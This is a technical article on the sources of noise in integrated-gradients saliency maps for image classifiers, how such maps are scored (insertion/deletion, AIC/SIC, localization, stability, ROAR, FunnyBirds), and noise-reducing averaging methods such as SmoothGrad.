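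The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from input to output on which every unit is active. For two inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other. Across L layers, the two inputs share 1/2ᴸ of their active routes, and this fraction is the correlation between their gradients. For 24 layers, it is about one in 17 million. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, slow this decay. In a 100-layer network with skip connections, the predicted correlation is between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how strongly the designers scale down each layer's contribution.

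*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still lists gradient shattering as a weakness that can make gradient-based attributions inconsistent or unstable. But Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed untrained networks, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. Many current image classifiers also have skip connections.

Shattering also fits poorly with the argument about correlated gradients. If gradients along the path were white noise, IG would average most of it away, and 200 steps would reduce the error by a factor of 14. The noise that remains in an IG map must come from errors that persist over much of the path. Shattering therefore explains speckle in plain gradient maps better than it explains speckle in IG maps.

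The most direct evidence that the network's own irregularity matters comes from changing the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that rounding off the kinks in the activation function gives smoother gradient maps. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to increase its error as much as possible within a small limit, has a similar effect. If no intensity may change by more than ε, the alteration can increase the error by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, so training against it reduces all the scattered derivatives at once. Gradient maps from these networks tend to look cleaner and follow the outlines of objects more closely. Myana and colleagues cite 2019 work by Etmann and colleagues for this connection. However, adversarial training also changes which features a network relies on, so the cleaner map describes a different classifier.

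Most of these studies used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Transformers divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Myana and colleagues report IG results for three networks of each kind. The transformers' maps had less speckle, with filter scores of 0.3 to 0.7 ten-millionths, compared with 1.3 to 10.7 ten-millionths for the convolutional networks. But their maps were no more stable. Over 100 photographs, the largest relative change in the map per relative change in the image averaged 19 to 30 for the convolutional networks and 21, 42 and 134 for the transformers.

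EVA-02, a transformer, had the least speckle of all six networks but the highest instability on this measure. The comparison is limited because the speckle score depends on the overall size of the attributions and the networks differ in more than their architecture. Still, it provides no evidence that using a transformer solves the problem, and it shows that an IG map can look clean and still be unstable.

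### The baseline

Any intensity that equals its baseline value receives zero attribution, as in the unmarked black parts of the killer whale. This is because integrated gradients multiplies the average derivative by the difference between the intensity and its baseline, which also spreads noise unevenly across the picture. Suppose the average derivative at two background pixels is off by 0.02. With a black baseline, the resulting attribution error is 0.018 for a pixel of intensity 0.9 and 0.002 for a pixel of intensity 0.1. A bright background will therefore look noisier than a dark one even if the network's gradients are equally erratic on both.

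If the baseline is a random image instead of a black one, the intensities that integrated gradients misses are scattered across the picture. When each baseline intensity is a random number between 0 and 1, about 2 per cent of them will fall within 0.01 of the photograph's own value. In an image with 150,528 intensities, that is roughly 3,000, and each receives almost no attribution however much the network uses it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns of such artefacts.

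The same article considers two other baselines, each with its own bias. A blurred copy of the photograph favours pixels that differ strongly from their neighbours, such as those in edges and fine texture. The image farthest from the photograph, with every intensity at the opposite end of its range, differs from it at every pixel. But this image contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it no longer represents missing evidence.

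The baseline also affects which gradients are integrated along the path. *IG2* (2024) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) on a straight line where x₂ is always the smaller input. The derivative with respect to x₂ is zero along this line, so x₂ gets zero attribution. The paper's proposed method uses the network's gradients to choose both the baseline and the path. In this example, it starts from (0, 1), where x₂ is the larger input, and gives x₂ a non-zero attribution. Each result explains the output relative to a different starting point, so neither is a numerical error.

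### Unfamiliar images along the path

With a black baseline, the early images on the path are much darker than ordinary training images, yet much of the rise in the model's output happens on them. Miglani and colleagues found that Inception-v3 completed 90 per cent of its rise within the first 28 per cent of the path on average. In one example, *Integrated Decision Gradients* describes the gradients at α = 0.02 alone as an excellent explanation, although the image at that point has moved only 2 per cent of the way from the baseline to the photograph.

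Training does little to constrain the gradient at such points. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) draws on a theorem from differential geometry, which shows that a function defined on a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with freely chosen derivatives perpendicular to the surface. If natural images form a surface within the space of all possible images, their labels constrain how the model's output changes along the surface but not how it changes away from it.

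Suppose two pixels, a and b, are equal in every natural image. The functions a, b and 6a − 5b then give the same output for all natural images, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, −5). For the input (1, 1) and a black baseline, the IG attributions to a and b equal these gradients.

The difference between the first gradient and the third is (5, −5), the gradient from the flat stretch in the earlier example. Whether that gradient matters therefore depends on the images the network is given. If a and b differ in natural images, for example because one is on the bird and the other on the background, the network's response to the difference affects its predictions. If they never differ, the response is there only because nothing in training would have removed it, though it could still matter to someone who alters images on purpose.

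*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* uses the theorem to argue that someone could deliberately train a network to produce misleading explanations. This does not imply that ordinary training leaves large unwanted gradients on darkened photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues mention the risk as a reason to keep a path close to the straight line, since straying further makes it more likely to cross unfamiliar regions, but they do not measure how much noise comes from those regions. One could test the conjecture by training the same network with and without darkened copies of its training images and comparing the IG maps.

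Some evidence also suggests that networks work well on moderately dark images. The output of Inception-v3 at 30 per cent of the path is usually close to its final value. But a correct output doesn't guarantee a meaningful gradient, as in the example of the three functions that agree on every natural image.

### Too few steps

Numerical error is the easiest cause to detect, because the completeness check usually reveals it. The sum needs more steps when the gradient is more irregular, because it uses one sampled gradient for each segment of the path, and the true gradient may vary widely within a segment.

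The completeness check can miss errors on saturated segments. Suppose that on the last 70 per cent of the path the gradient for two pixels alternates between (5, −5) and (−5, 5) over short intervals of equal length. The exact contribution to each pixel is zero. If all the sampled points happen to fall on intervals where the gradient is (5, −5), the sum gives +3.5 and −3.5. These errors cancel, so the gap in completeness is zero and the sum looks exact. A safer check is to double the number of steps and compare the two maps pixel by pixel.

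Rounding can also cause differences between maps. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, noticed stark visual differences between the maps Guided IG produced on a GPU and on a CPU. Guided IG chooses which pixels to move by ranking their partial derivatives, so a tiny rounding difference can change the choice and therefore the path. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem either, because completeness holds for both paths.

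### Which remedy suits which cause

Each cause calls for a different change to the method, and in one case to the network.

| Cause | Evidence that it affects IG maps | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated segments | Measurements on 2,500 photographs and three networks; disagreement over whether the result is noise | Reduce the weight of the flat part, or drop it as Split IG does |
| Correlated gradients | A plot for one photograph and indirect support from larger measurements | Choose a path that avoids the large sideways gradients |
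| Irregular gradients | Manipulated IG maps; otherwise mostly evidence from plain gradients | Average over nearby images, or train a smoother network |
| Baseline | Follows from the formula | Choose another baseline, or average over several |
| Unfamiliar images | Possible in theory, conjectured for ordinary networks | Choose a path through more natural images |
| Too few steps | Measurable for any single map | Add steps |

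Some of these remedies conflict. Dropping the flat part of the path removes the gradients that contribute least to the change in output, but it leaves the explanation dependent on the darkest images, which are the least like the training data. If such images are a serious source of noise, this could make the map worse. A path that avoids large gradients may have to leave the straight line and pass through images with some pixels at full brightness and others still black, which differ from the training data in another way.

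When a method reduces the noise, that is only weak evidence of what caused the noise. For example, averaging IG over noisy copies of a photograph changes both the gradients along the path and every pixel's distance from the baseline. If the averaged map is cleaner, either change could be responsible.

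## How saliency maps are scored

No one knows the correct attribution of every pixel for a real classifier, so researchers score saliency maps indirectly. Some scores measure how the classifier's output changes as pixels are revealed or hidden in order of attribution. Others compare the map with an outline of the object, or measure how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. All of these scores can improve without the map explaining the classifier's behavior any better.

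### Revealing and hiding pixels

*RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, introduced the insertion and deletion scores. They argue that a score based on human judgement cannot show whether an explanation has found the true cause of a decision, so their scores use only the classifier's own output. The insertion score takes four steps:

1. Sort the pixels from highest to lowest attribution.
2. Start with a blank image and record the classifier's confidence in the class.
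3. Copy the next group of pixels from the photograph and record the confidence again.
4. When the photograph is complete, compute the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels revealed.

Suppose a photograph of a bird is divided into four equal parts, which are revealed to the model in the order a map ranks them. One map ranks the head first, and the model's confidences are 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.6875. Another map ranks two patches of sky first, and the confidences are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.4375. Both curves end at 0.9 because both end with the whole photograph. The first map scores higher because the parts that raise the confidence most come earlier in its ranking.

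The details vary between papers. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) averages the confidences after each insertion and leaves out the blank image. This method would give 0.8 and 0.55 here. Yang and colleagues start from a black image, reveal 5 per cent of the pixels at a time, and also report a version that divides each confidence by the confidence for the original photograph.

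Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For IG on Inception V3, Yang and colleagues report 0.348, while Singhi and Kumari, who tried to reproduce the work, report 0.135. Singhi and Kumari used fewer steps, but doubling their steps from 64 to 128 raised the score by only 0.002, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as different trained weights.

The deletion score starts with the photograph, removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, and measures the area under the falling curve, so lower is better. It can reflect an omission that the insertion score does not. Suppose the classifier is fully confident whenever the head (a) or the tail (b) is visible, and the other two parts (c and d) have no effect. The rankings a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d both have an insertion score of 0.875, because a alone is enough. But removing a and then c leaves the tail in place,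 so the second ranking has a deletion score of 0.625, compared with 0.375 for the first.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, whereas insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add secondary evidence sooner. Dividing the image into a finer grid improved the deletion score of the paper's method from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The researchers prefer deletion because its first images are close to the photograph, while insertion starts from a black image.

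A common objection is that both procedures give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may then change because the image is unfamiliar, not because the missing pixels were important. Using the same classifier and starting image for every method does not fully answer this objection, because the intermediate images still differ. A map with compact bright areas reveals recognisable pieces of the photograph, while a speckled map reveals isolated dots on black, so a speckled map may score badly even if it ranks the pixels correctly.

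The starting image can also suit one method better than another. IG with a black baseline explains the change from a black image to the photograph, which is what insertion from black measures. Blur IG explains the change from a blurred image, so insertion from black tests it on a comparison it was not designed to explain.

A comparison between methods also has to use the same classifier. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains classifiers so that their explanations have better insertion and deletion scores. A higher score can therefore come from a change in the classifier alone.

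#### Noise that leaves the order unchanged

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the attributions. A map that gives four pixels attributions of 10, 6, 3 and 1 gets the same scores as one that gives them 10, 9.9, 0.2 and 0.1, although the two maps look different. Noise that changes the values but not the order therefore has no effect on the scores. If each step inserts or deletes 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel image, it changes about 2,500 pixels, and changes of order within that group don't affect the scores either.

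The insertion score depends on the order of a map's values but not on their size. This does no harm if someone only wants to know which regions matter most. It is a problem when a paper uses a higher insertion score as evidence that a map has less visible noise, because viewers see the values as well as the order.

Myana and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the methods they compared differ little on scores of this kind. They also show that the middle half of their method's scores overlaps substantially with the middle half of its closest competitor's. But two methods can have overlapping ranges and still perform differently, because some photographs are easy for every method and others hard, which widens both ranges. Since all the methods are scored on the same photographs, a better test would be to compare their scores on each photograph.

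### Counting information instead of pixels

The Accuracy Information Curve (AIC) and Softmax Information Curve (SIC) measure how much image information has been restored rather than how many pixels, because ten per cent of a photograph's pixels can be a patch of plain sky or a bird's whole head. *XRAI* (2019), by Kapishnikov and three colleagues, introduced both curves, along with a method that assigns attributions to regions.

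Yang and colleagues blur each photograph with a radius of 20 pixels, then restore the original values of the pixels with the highest attributions. They do this for 25 fractions of the pixels between none and all. The information level of each partly restored image is its compressed file size divided by that of the original photograph. Plain areas compress well, so restoring sky raises the information level less than restoring feathers.

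Both metrics then sort the images from all photographs into 100 bins by information level. AIC plots the share of images in each bin that the classifier labels correctly. SIC divides the classifier's confidence in each image by its confidence in the original photograph, then plots the median of these ratios in each bin. The score for each metric is the area under its curve, and higher is better.

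AIC and SIC partly measure how compact a map is, because they use file size to measure information. Restoring scattered pixels produces a grainy image, which compresses badly. A speckled map therefore reaches a given accuracy at a higher information level than a compact map that restores equally useful pixels, so it scores lower. One defense of this is that a grainy image does contain more detail.

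SIC can also give two methods the same minimum score. If the median ratio is zero in every bin except the last, where the photograph is complete, the area under the curve with 100 bins is 0.005. Singhi and Kumari report exactly 0.005 for both IG and Guided IG on four of their ten networks, so SIC cannot show which method is better on those networks.

*XRAI* supports its scores with two observations. A random ranking of pixels scores poorly at all information levels, which is a useful minimum check. The scores also rank the methods in line with general consensus and with how the maps look. This is weaker evidence, because people might prefer maps that look tidy, and a score that agrees with them would then have the same bias.

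#### Replacing file size with MS-SSIM

Yang and colleagues replace file size with the multi-scale structural similarity index (MS-SSIM), which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik published in 2003 for assessing image quality. It compares small windows of two images by their brightness, contrast and structure. Write μ for the mean of a window, σ for its standard deviation, and σ₁₂ for the covariance between the two windows. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the three comparisons are

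brightness: l = 2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)

contrast: c = 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

structure: s = σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂)

The brightness, contrast and structure terms each equal 1 when the two windows match in that respect. For example, if blurring halves the standard deviation of a window from 2 to 1, the contrast term is 4/5 = 0.8. The method repeats the contrast and structure comparisons on smaller and smaller copies of the images, but compares brightness only on the smallest copy. It then raises the results to a fixed exponent for each scale and multiplies them together. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the final score runs from 0 to 1.

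They made the change because, with file size, few images fall into the bins for low information levels, so the curves vary erratically there. MS-SSIM spreads the images more evenly and gives smoother curves. These curves are more precise, but they may not measure the right quantity, because MS-SSIM was built to discount differences that people hardly notice, and a classifier may use such differences.

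The choice of information measure can reverse a result. Singhi and Kumari tested whether IDGI improves Blur IG on MobileNetV2. IDGI lowered the AIC score from 0.570 to 0.531 with file size as the measure, but raised it from 0.287 to 0.297 with MS-SSIM. The same reversal occurred on ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2. Both versions of AIC use the same restored images and classifier outputs, so the reversal comes entirely from the information measure.

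### Overlap with the object

Localization scores compare the saliency map with a region people marked as the object. The comparison can use the ranking of the attributions or a threshold that turns the map into a mask.

ROC-AUC uses the order of the pixels when ranked by attribution. It is the probability that a randomly chosen object pixel has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen background pixel, with ties counting as half. If two object pixels have attributions of 0.8 and 0.4 and two background pixels have 0.6 and 0.1, the object pixel is higher in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. A random map scores 0.5 on average.

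Intersection over union (IoU) and F1 are computed from a mask. IoU is the number of pixels in both the mask and the object divided by the number in at least one of them. F1 combines precision, the share of the mask that lies on the object, with recall, the share of the object that the mask covers. For a single mask, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank masks in the same order.

The cut-off matters more than the choice between IoU and F1. Yang and colleagues choose the cut-off with the best F1 for each image, which requires knowing where the object is. Myana and colleagues scale each map to the range 0 to 1 and average the scores over 19 fixed cut-offs, from 0.05 to 0.95.

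Suppose an object consists of four pixels with attributions of 1, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, and every background pixel has an attribution of zero. The best cut-off separates the object perfectly from the background, so IoU and F1 are both 1. But all 19 fixed cut-offs are above 0.03, so each mask contains only one of the four pixels and the average IoU is 0.25. Replacing every attribution with its square root keeps the pixels in the same order but raises 0.03 to 0.17. Three of the fixed cut-offs now produce masks that contain the whole object, and the average IoU rises to 0.37.

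Fixed cut-offs therefore penalise maps with a few very high values, while choosing the best cut-off for each image removes this penalty completely. Yang and colleagues report that IDGI improves F1 on all eleven of their networks, but it has the lowest average IoU of six methods on all six networks that Myana and colleagues tested. The difference in cut-offs probably explains much of this disagreement, though the papers also use different networks and object outlines.

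Choosing the best cut-off also guarantees a minimum score. If the object fills a share p of the image, a mask that covers the whole image has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For an object that fills half the image, this is 0.67. The F1 scores that Yang and colleagues report all lie between 0.645 and 0.745, so a large part of each score may reflect object size.

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the mask labels correctly, has a similar problem, because an empty mask labels every background pixel correctly. On the ViT-Base network, all six methods that Myana and colleagues compared have a pixel accuracy between 0.694 and 0.711, although the highest average IoU is more than sixteen times the lowest. A paper also has to state which outlines it used. Singhi and Kumari did not attempt to reproduce IDGI's localization results because the outline dataset has three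 versions and the original paper did not say which one it used.

All these scores are based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the object. If the classifier also uses the background, as in the butterfly example, a correct map scores badly. One defense is that a classifier that works in many different settings must rely mostly on the object, so the exceptions should average out over thousands of photographs. This is plausible when the difference between two methods is large, but less convincing when it is small, because a method that leaves out real evidence in the background would score slightly better on every photograph that contains such evidence.

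### Stability and measured noise

Stability scores compare the map of an image x with the maps of slightly altered images z. Write e(x) for the map of x and ‖ ‖ for the square root of the sum of squares. Max sensitivity is the largest distance between the maps when no intensity changes by more than r:

max ‖e(z) − e(x)‖

Relative input stability divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image, and again takes the largest value:

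max (‖e(z) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖) / (‖z − x‖ / ‖x‖)

Lower is better for both max sensitivity and relative input stability. Suppose a map of size 1 changes by 0.1 when an image of size 100 changes by 1. Max sensitivity is 0.1, and relative input stability is the map's relative change divided by the image's, or 0.1/0.01 = 10.

Testing every possible altered image is impossible, so Myana and colleagues draw 50 random alterations per photograph with r = 0.1. The result can only underestimate the true maximum. For IG on ResNet101, random alterations gave a max sensitivity of 0.69, while a search for harmful alterations that left the predicted class unchanged gave a median of 2.04 over the photographs.

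Randomly altering an image shows how its saliency map responds to ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. Singhi and Kumari test another disturbance, JPEG compression, by comparing a photograph's maps before and after compression. Neither test distinguishes mistaken changes in the map from those that follow a real change in the classifier's response.

Stability scores need many maps per photograph, so Myana and colleagues also propose two noise measures that need only one map. Both estimate a noise variance σ² and report −log₁₀(σ²), which they call log-inverse noise variance (LINV). Higher values mean less measured noise.

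LINV-C takes its variance from the 3 × 3 speckle filter described earlier. LINV-P cuts the map into small patches and computes their variance along a set of independent directions. Real structure that many patches share, such as edges, should produce large variances in a few directions, while random noise should spread evenly over all of them. The method removes the largest variances one at a time until the mean of the rest equals their median, which indicates that no unusually large ones remain. It uses that mean as its estimate of the noise.

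Both estimates depend on assumptions about what noise looks like. LINV-P assumes that it is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere. LINV-C's filter weights add up to zero along every row and every column, so a map of vertical stripes with random brightness gets a noise estimate of zero, even though it is obviously disordered.

### A constant map and a smaller map

Two manipulations show what each score can detect. The first replaces the map with the same positive value at every pixel of every image. The second divides every attribution in an ordinary map by ten, which keeps the proportions between pixels the same.

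| Score | Constant map | Map divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, deletion, AIC, SIC | Depends on how the software orders ties | No change |
| ROC-AUC | 0.5, the same as chance | No change |
| F1 at the best cut-off | 2p/(1 + p) for an object filling a share p | No change |
| IoU over fixed cut-offs | Undefined until one decides how to scale a constant | No change |
| Max sensitivity | 0, the best possible | Ten times better |
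| Relative input stability | 0, the best possible | No change |
| LINV-C and LINV-P | Infinite, the best possible | Rises by 2 |

The constant map gets a perfect result on every score for stability and noise. The uniform map discussed earlier, which satisfies completeness, has a max sensitivity close to 0. If altering the input changes the output by 0.1, a uniform map with 50,176 pixels changes by 0.1/√50,176, or about 0.0004. The max sensitivity of IG on ResNet101 is more than a thousand times as high.

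A gain in stability or LINV is therefore informative only if the map still distinguishes between pixels. For this reason, Myana and colleagues recommend using their noise estimates together with scores for faithfulness and localization.

Dividing every value in a saliency map by ten divides the map's variance by 100, which raises LINV by 2. The mean squared error that Singhi and Kumari use to compare maps before and after compression shrinks by the same factor of 100. Scaling all maps to the same magnitude before scoring them would remove this effect.

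The size of a map's values matters in practice because it varies widely between attribution methods. IG maps can contain large positive and negative values that cancel in the sum, while a method that divides each change in output using positive weights produces less cancellation. On ResNet101, the max sensitivity of IG is about 8,000 times that of ERIG, but its relative input stability is only about 28 times as high. The second ratio is the fairer comparison, and it is still large.

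The same problem affects the evidence for LINV. Across six methods and six networks, Myana and colleagues found rank correlations (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.91 and 0.92 between the two LINV estimates and max sensitivity. The correlations with relative input stability were only 0.52 and 0.55, and they fell to 0.17 and 0.23 without ERIG. LINV and max sensitivity both depend on the size of the map, but relative input stability does not, so much of their close agreement may come from size alone.

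### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues proposed the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to address the objection that hiding pixels produces unfamiliar images. They compute a saliency map for every image in the dataset, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and train a new classifier on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new classifier could not get from the remaining pixels. They repeat the training five times for each method and share of pixels because results vary between runs.

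Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data for which they knew the informative features. Accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of all features had been removed and the removal reached the informative ones. They also note a limitation of the procedure, that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

IG does poorly on this test. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, the retrained classifier kept its original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did not highlight the pixels that contribute most, despite satisfying its axioms. That comparison covered eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which requires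 120 training runs, so it was not attempted on ImageNet.

The blind spot may explain part of this result. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a new classifier can often infer scattered missing pixels from those that remain. Removing a solid block takes away the neighbours as well. IG could therefore rank the right pixels highly even if removing them reduces accuracy only a little.

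*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports that a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients is one of the best performers on ROAR. This version computes the gradient for many noisy copies of an image, squares each partial derivative, and averages the results. Squaring before averaging can change how pixels rank, whereas squaring a finished map would not change the order of its absolute values. If a pixel's derivative is +2 in one copy and −2 in another, its average is 0, but the average of its squares is 4. A pixel with a derivative of 1 in both copies scores 1 either way. The first pixel therefore ranks below the second without squaring and above it with squaring.

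This result suggests that pixels whose influence changes direction can still carry information about the class. IDGI and ERIG also square partial derivatives, but they do so at points along a path and weight the squares by the change in output, so the ROAR result supports these methods only indirectly.

One criticism of ROAR, made in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, is that the retrained classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If the removed pixels form the outline of a bird, the classifier can still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole, so an accurate map would score worse than it should. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes this clue harder to use by filling each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels. It also avoids retraining, which saves most of the computing time.

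*GANMEX* (2020) criticizes ROAR for measuring a series of new classifiers instead of the one that the map explains. The new classifiers may use evidence that the original ignored. ROAR therefore reveals more about which pixels carry information in the dataset than about what one network does, which is still useful to a researcher studying the data.

Both tests also seem to favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version presented at a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and ROAD. The CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this. Two competing methods did slightly better than the researchers' own, and the researchers suspected that this was because the competing maps were smoother. When they smoothed their own maps, their method performed similarly to the other two. Smoothing may bring out regions that really matter, but it adds no information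 about the classifier. ROAR and ROAD are therefore poor tests of whether a method that smooths its maps has made them more faithful.

### Randomising the network

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned about the classes.

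Plain gradients passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps still showed the object's outlines after much of the network had become random. The constant map also fails because it never changes, though it gets good stability scores for the same reason.

With a black baseline, bright parts of the photograph can remain visible in an IG map even when the derivatives are random. This does not mean that IG ignores the network. Random derivatives scramble the signs of the map's values even where the photograph's brightness persists, so comparing signed values as well as absolute ones helps to separate the network's effect from the photograph's.

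Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced a different random map for every set of weights would also pass. The tests can rule out a method, but they cannot rank the methods that pass or measure how much noise their maps contain.

### Images with known parts

Synthetic images allow a more direct test. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, contains images of artificial birds assembled from labelled parts. Because a program draws the images, researchers can remove a beak or a wing and measure how the classifier's output changes, and they know which combinations of parts are enough to identify each class.

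Myana and colleagues describe the scoring. The importance of a part is the sum of the attributions inside its outline, after widening the outline slightly to include the edges. The protocol then compares these sums with the effects of changing the bird:

- Completeness: whether the important parts are sufficient to identify the class, whether keeping only them preserves the prediction, and whether removing them changes it. The score also falls if the map includes parts whose removal changes the class score by less than 5 per cent.
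- Correctness: whether the order of the parts matches the size of the drop in the class score when each part disappears. A score of 0.5 means no relation.
- Contrastivity: whether the attribution moves to the right parts when one asks about a different class.

The correctness score tests the map against the behaviour of the classifier it explains, without assuming that the classifier uses every part of the object. Guided IG and Blur IG both failed this test on ResNet-50, scoring about 0.44, which means their rankings of the parts were slightly negatively correlated with the measured effects.

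The test measures speckle poorly, because positive and negative noise cancel when the attributions inside a part are added up. A speckled wing and a smooth wing with the same total therefore get the same importance. The birds are also much simpler than photographs, so a method that identifies the correct wing may still fail on fur or foliage. The usual defence of the test is that failure on images with a known answer is a reason to trust a method less on other images.

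### When the scores disagree

The ranking of methods often depends on the score used. In the experiments by Myana and colleagues, SmoothGrad has the lowest insertion score of six methods on all six ImageNet networks, but the second-highest average IoU on five of them. It also has the highest correctness score on two of the three FunnyBirds networks. Rankings can differ even between scores that share a purpose, such as AIC and insertion. On ResNet101, IG has the highest AIC score of all six methods, but its insertion score is well below that of IDGI.

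Measures of a map's concentration also give conflicting rankings. ERIG has the most concentrated maps on all six networks by one measure of entropy, but IDGI ranks first on five of the six by the Gini coefficient, which rises when a few pixels hold most of the total. Neither measure uses the positions of the pixels, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave both unchanged.

Myana and colleagues isolated one cause of such disagreement by changing only the signs in ERIG's attributions. ERIG normally gives every pixel a positive share of each change in output. In their version, each share takes the sign of the pixel's partial derivative. On all six networks, the average IoU rose, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, and the insertion score fell, by 0.04 to 0.30.

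Background pixels tend to push the output in different directions at different points on the path, so their positive and negative attributions cancel. This removes attribution outside the object, which improves localization. But a pixel whose influence changes direction along the path can still affect the output for the complete photograph, and the insertion and deletion metrics measure that effect. If this explanation is right, the signed map is cleaner partly because it leaves out pixels that affect the classifier's output.

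The scores can disagree in this way and still be useful, because they measure different properties. But insertion, AIC and SIC all start from the same ranking of pixels, and ROC-AUC, F1 and IoU all use the same object outlines, so improving all six gives evidence from two kinds of test rather than six independent ones.

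## Reducing noise by averaging over inputs, baselines and regions

Some methods average many gradients or IG maps without changing how each one is calculated. They can average over noisy copies of the photograph, several baselines, or neighbouring pixels. Averaging removes differences between the results while keeping what they share, so it helps only if those differences are noise.

### SmoothGrad

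Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to a photograph n times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is an image of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They express σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest intensity, and found that 10 to 20 per cent best balanced a sharp map with preserving the structure of the photograph. On a scale from 0 to 255, 10 per cent is a standard deviation of about 25, which makes the copies visibly grainy.

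The maps changed little beyond 50 copies. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so going from 50 to 200 takes four times as much computation and only halves the error.

Smilkov et al. compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than IG maps or plain gradient maps. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background, but they could not explain why.

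SmoothGrad addresses irregular gradients by explaining a different function, F_σ(x), which is the average output of the network over all noisy copies of x. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of F_σ. Myana and colleagues note that F_σ is smooth even for a ReLU network and approaches F as σ shrinks to zero. The upper bound on how fast the gradient of F_σ can change is inversely proportional to σ.

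The rippled function from earlier, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), shows how strongly the result depends on σ. Its derivative swings between −9 and 11. Smoothing with σ = 0.001 narrows that range only to about −5 to 7, while σ = 0.003 narrows it to 0.89 to 1.11.

Smoothing can remove real detail in the same way. A network might detect a faint lesion by the difference in brightness between a spot and its surroundings, each represented here by one pixel. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as the difference goes from 0.04 to 0.06, the derivative at 0.05 is 50. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 on both pixels almost always pushes the difference out of that range, so the averaged derivative falls to 2.8. A broad feature with a constant derivative of 3 keeps its value and now ranks above the lesion. Real lesions cover many pixels, so a network may be able to average out some of the noise. Still, this effect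 could help explain why smoothing did so badly on the retinal scans.

The added noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. For a completely black pixel, half of the noisy values are below zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and proposes adapting the sampling to the image. It puts the share of this "inherent noise" at up to 12.62 per cent, but that figure comes from the probability of leaving the valid range, which doesn't measure how much those samples change the map.

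Related methods add noise to the network's parameters instead. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with methods that average over the network's parameters, and *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes one of these, FusionGrad, as a mixture of SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad. An average over altered parameters describes a family of similar networks, so it reflects the network in use less directly than an average over inputs does.

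### Smoothing IG maps instead of gradients

Applying SmoothGrad to plain gradients does not solve saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.2 moves the input to the sloping part of the function only about once in 3.5 million samples, so the averaged gradient is still almost zero.

Smilkov and colleagues found that the same averaging also made IG maps more coherent. By completeness, the averaged attributions add up to F_σ(x) − F(x′), the smoothed output at the photograph minus the unsmoothed output at the baseline.

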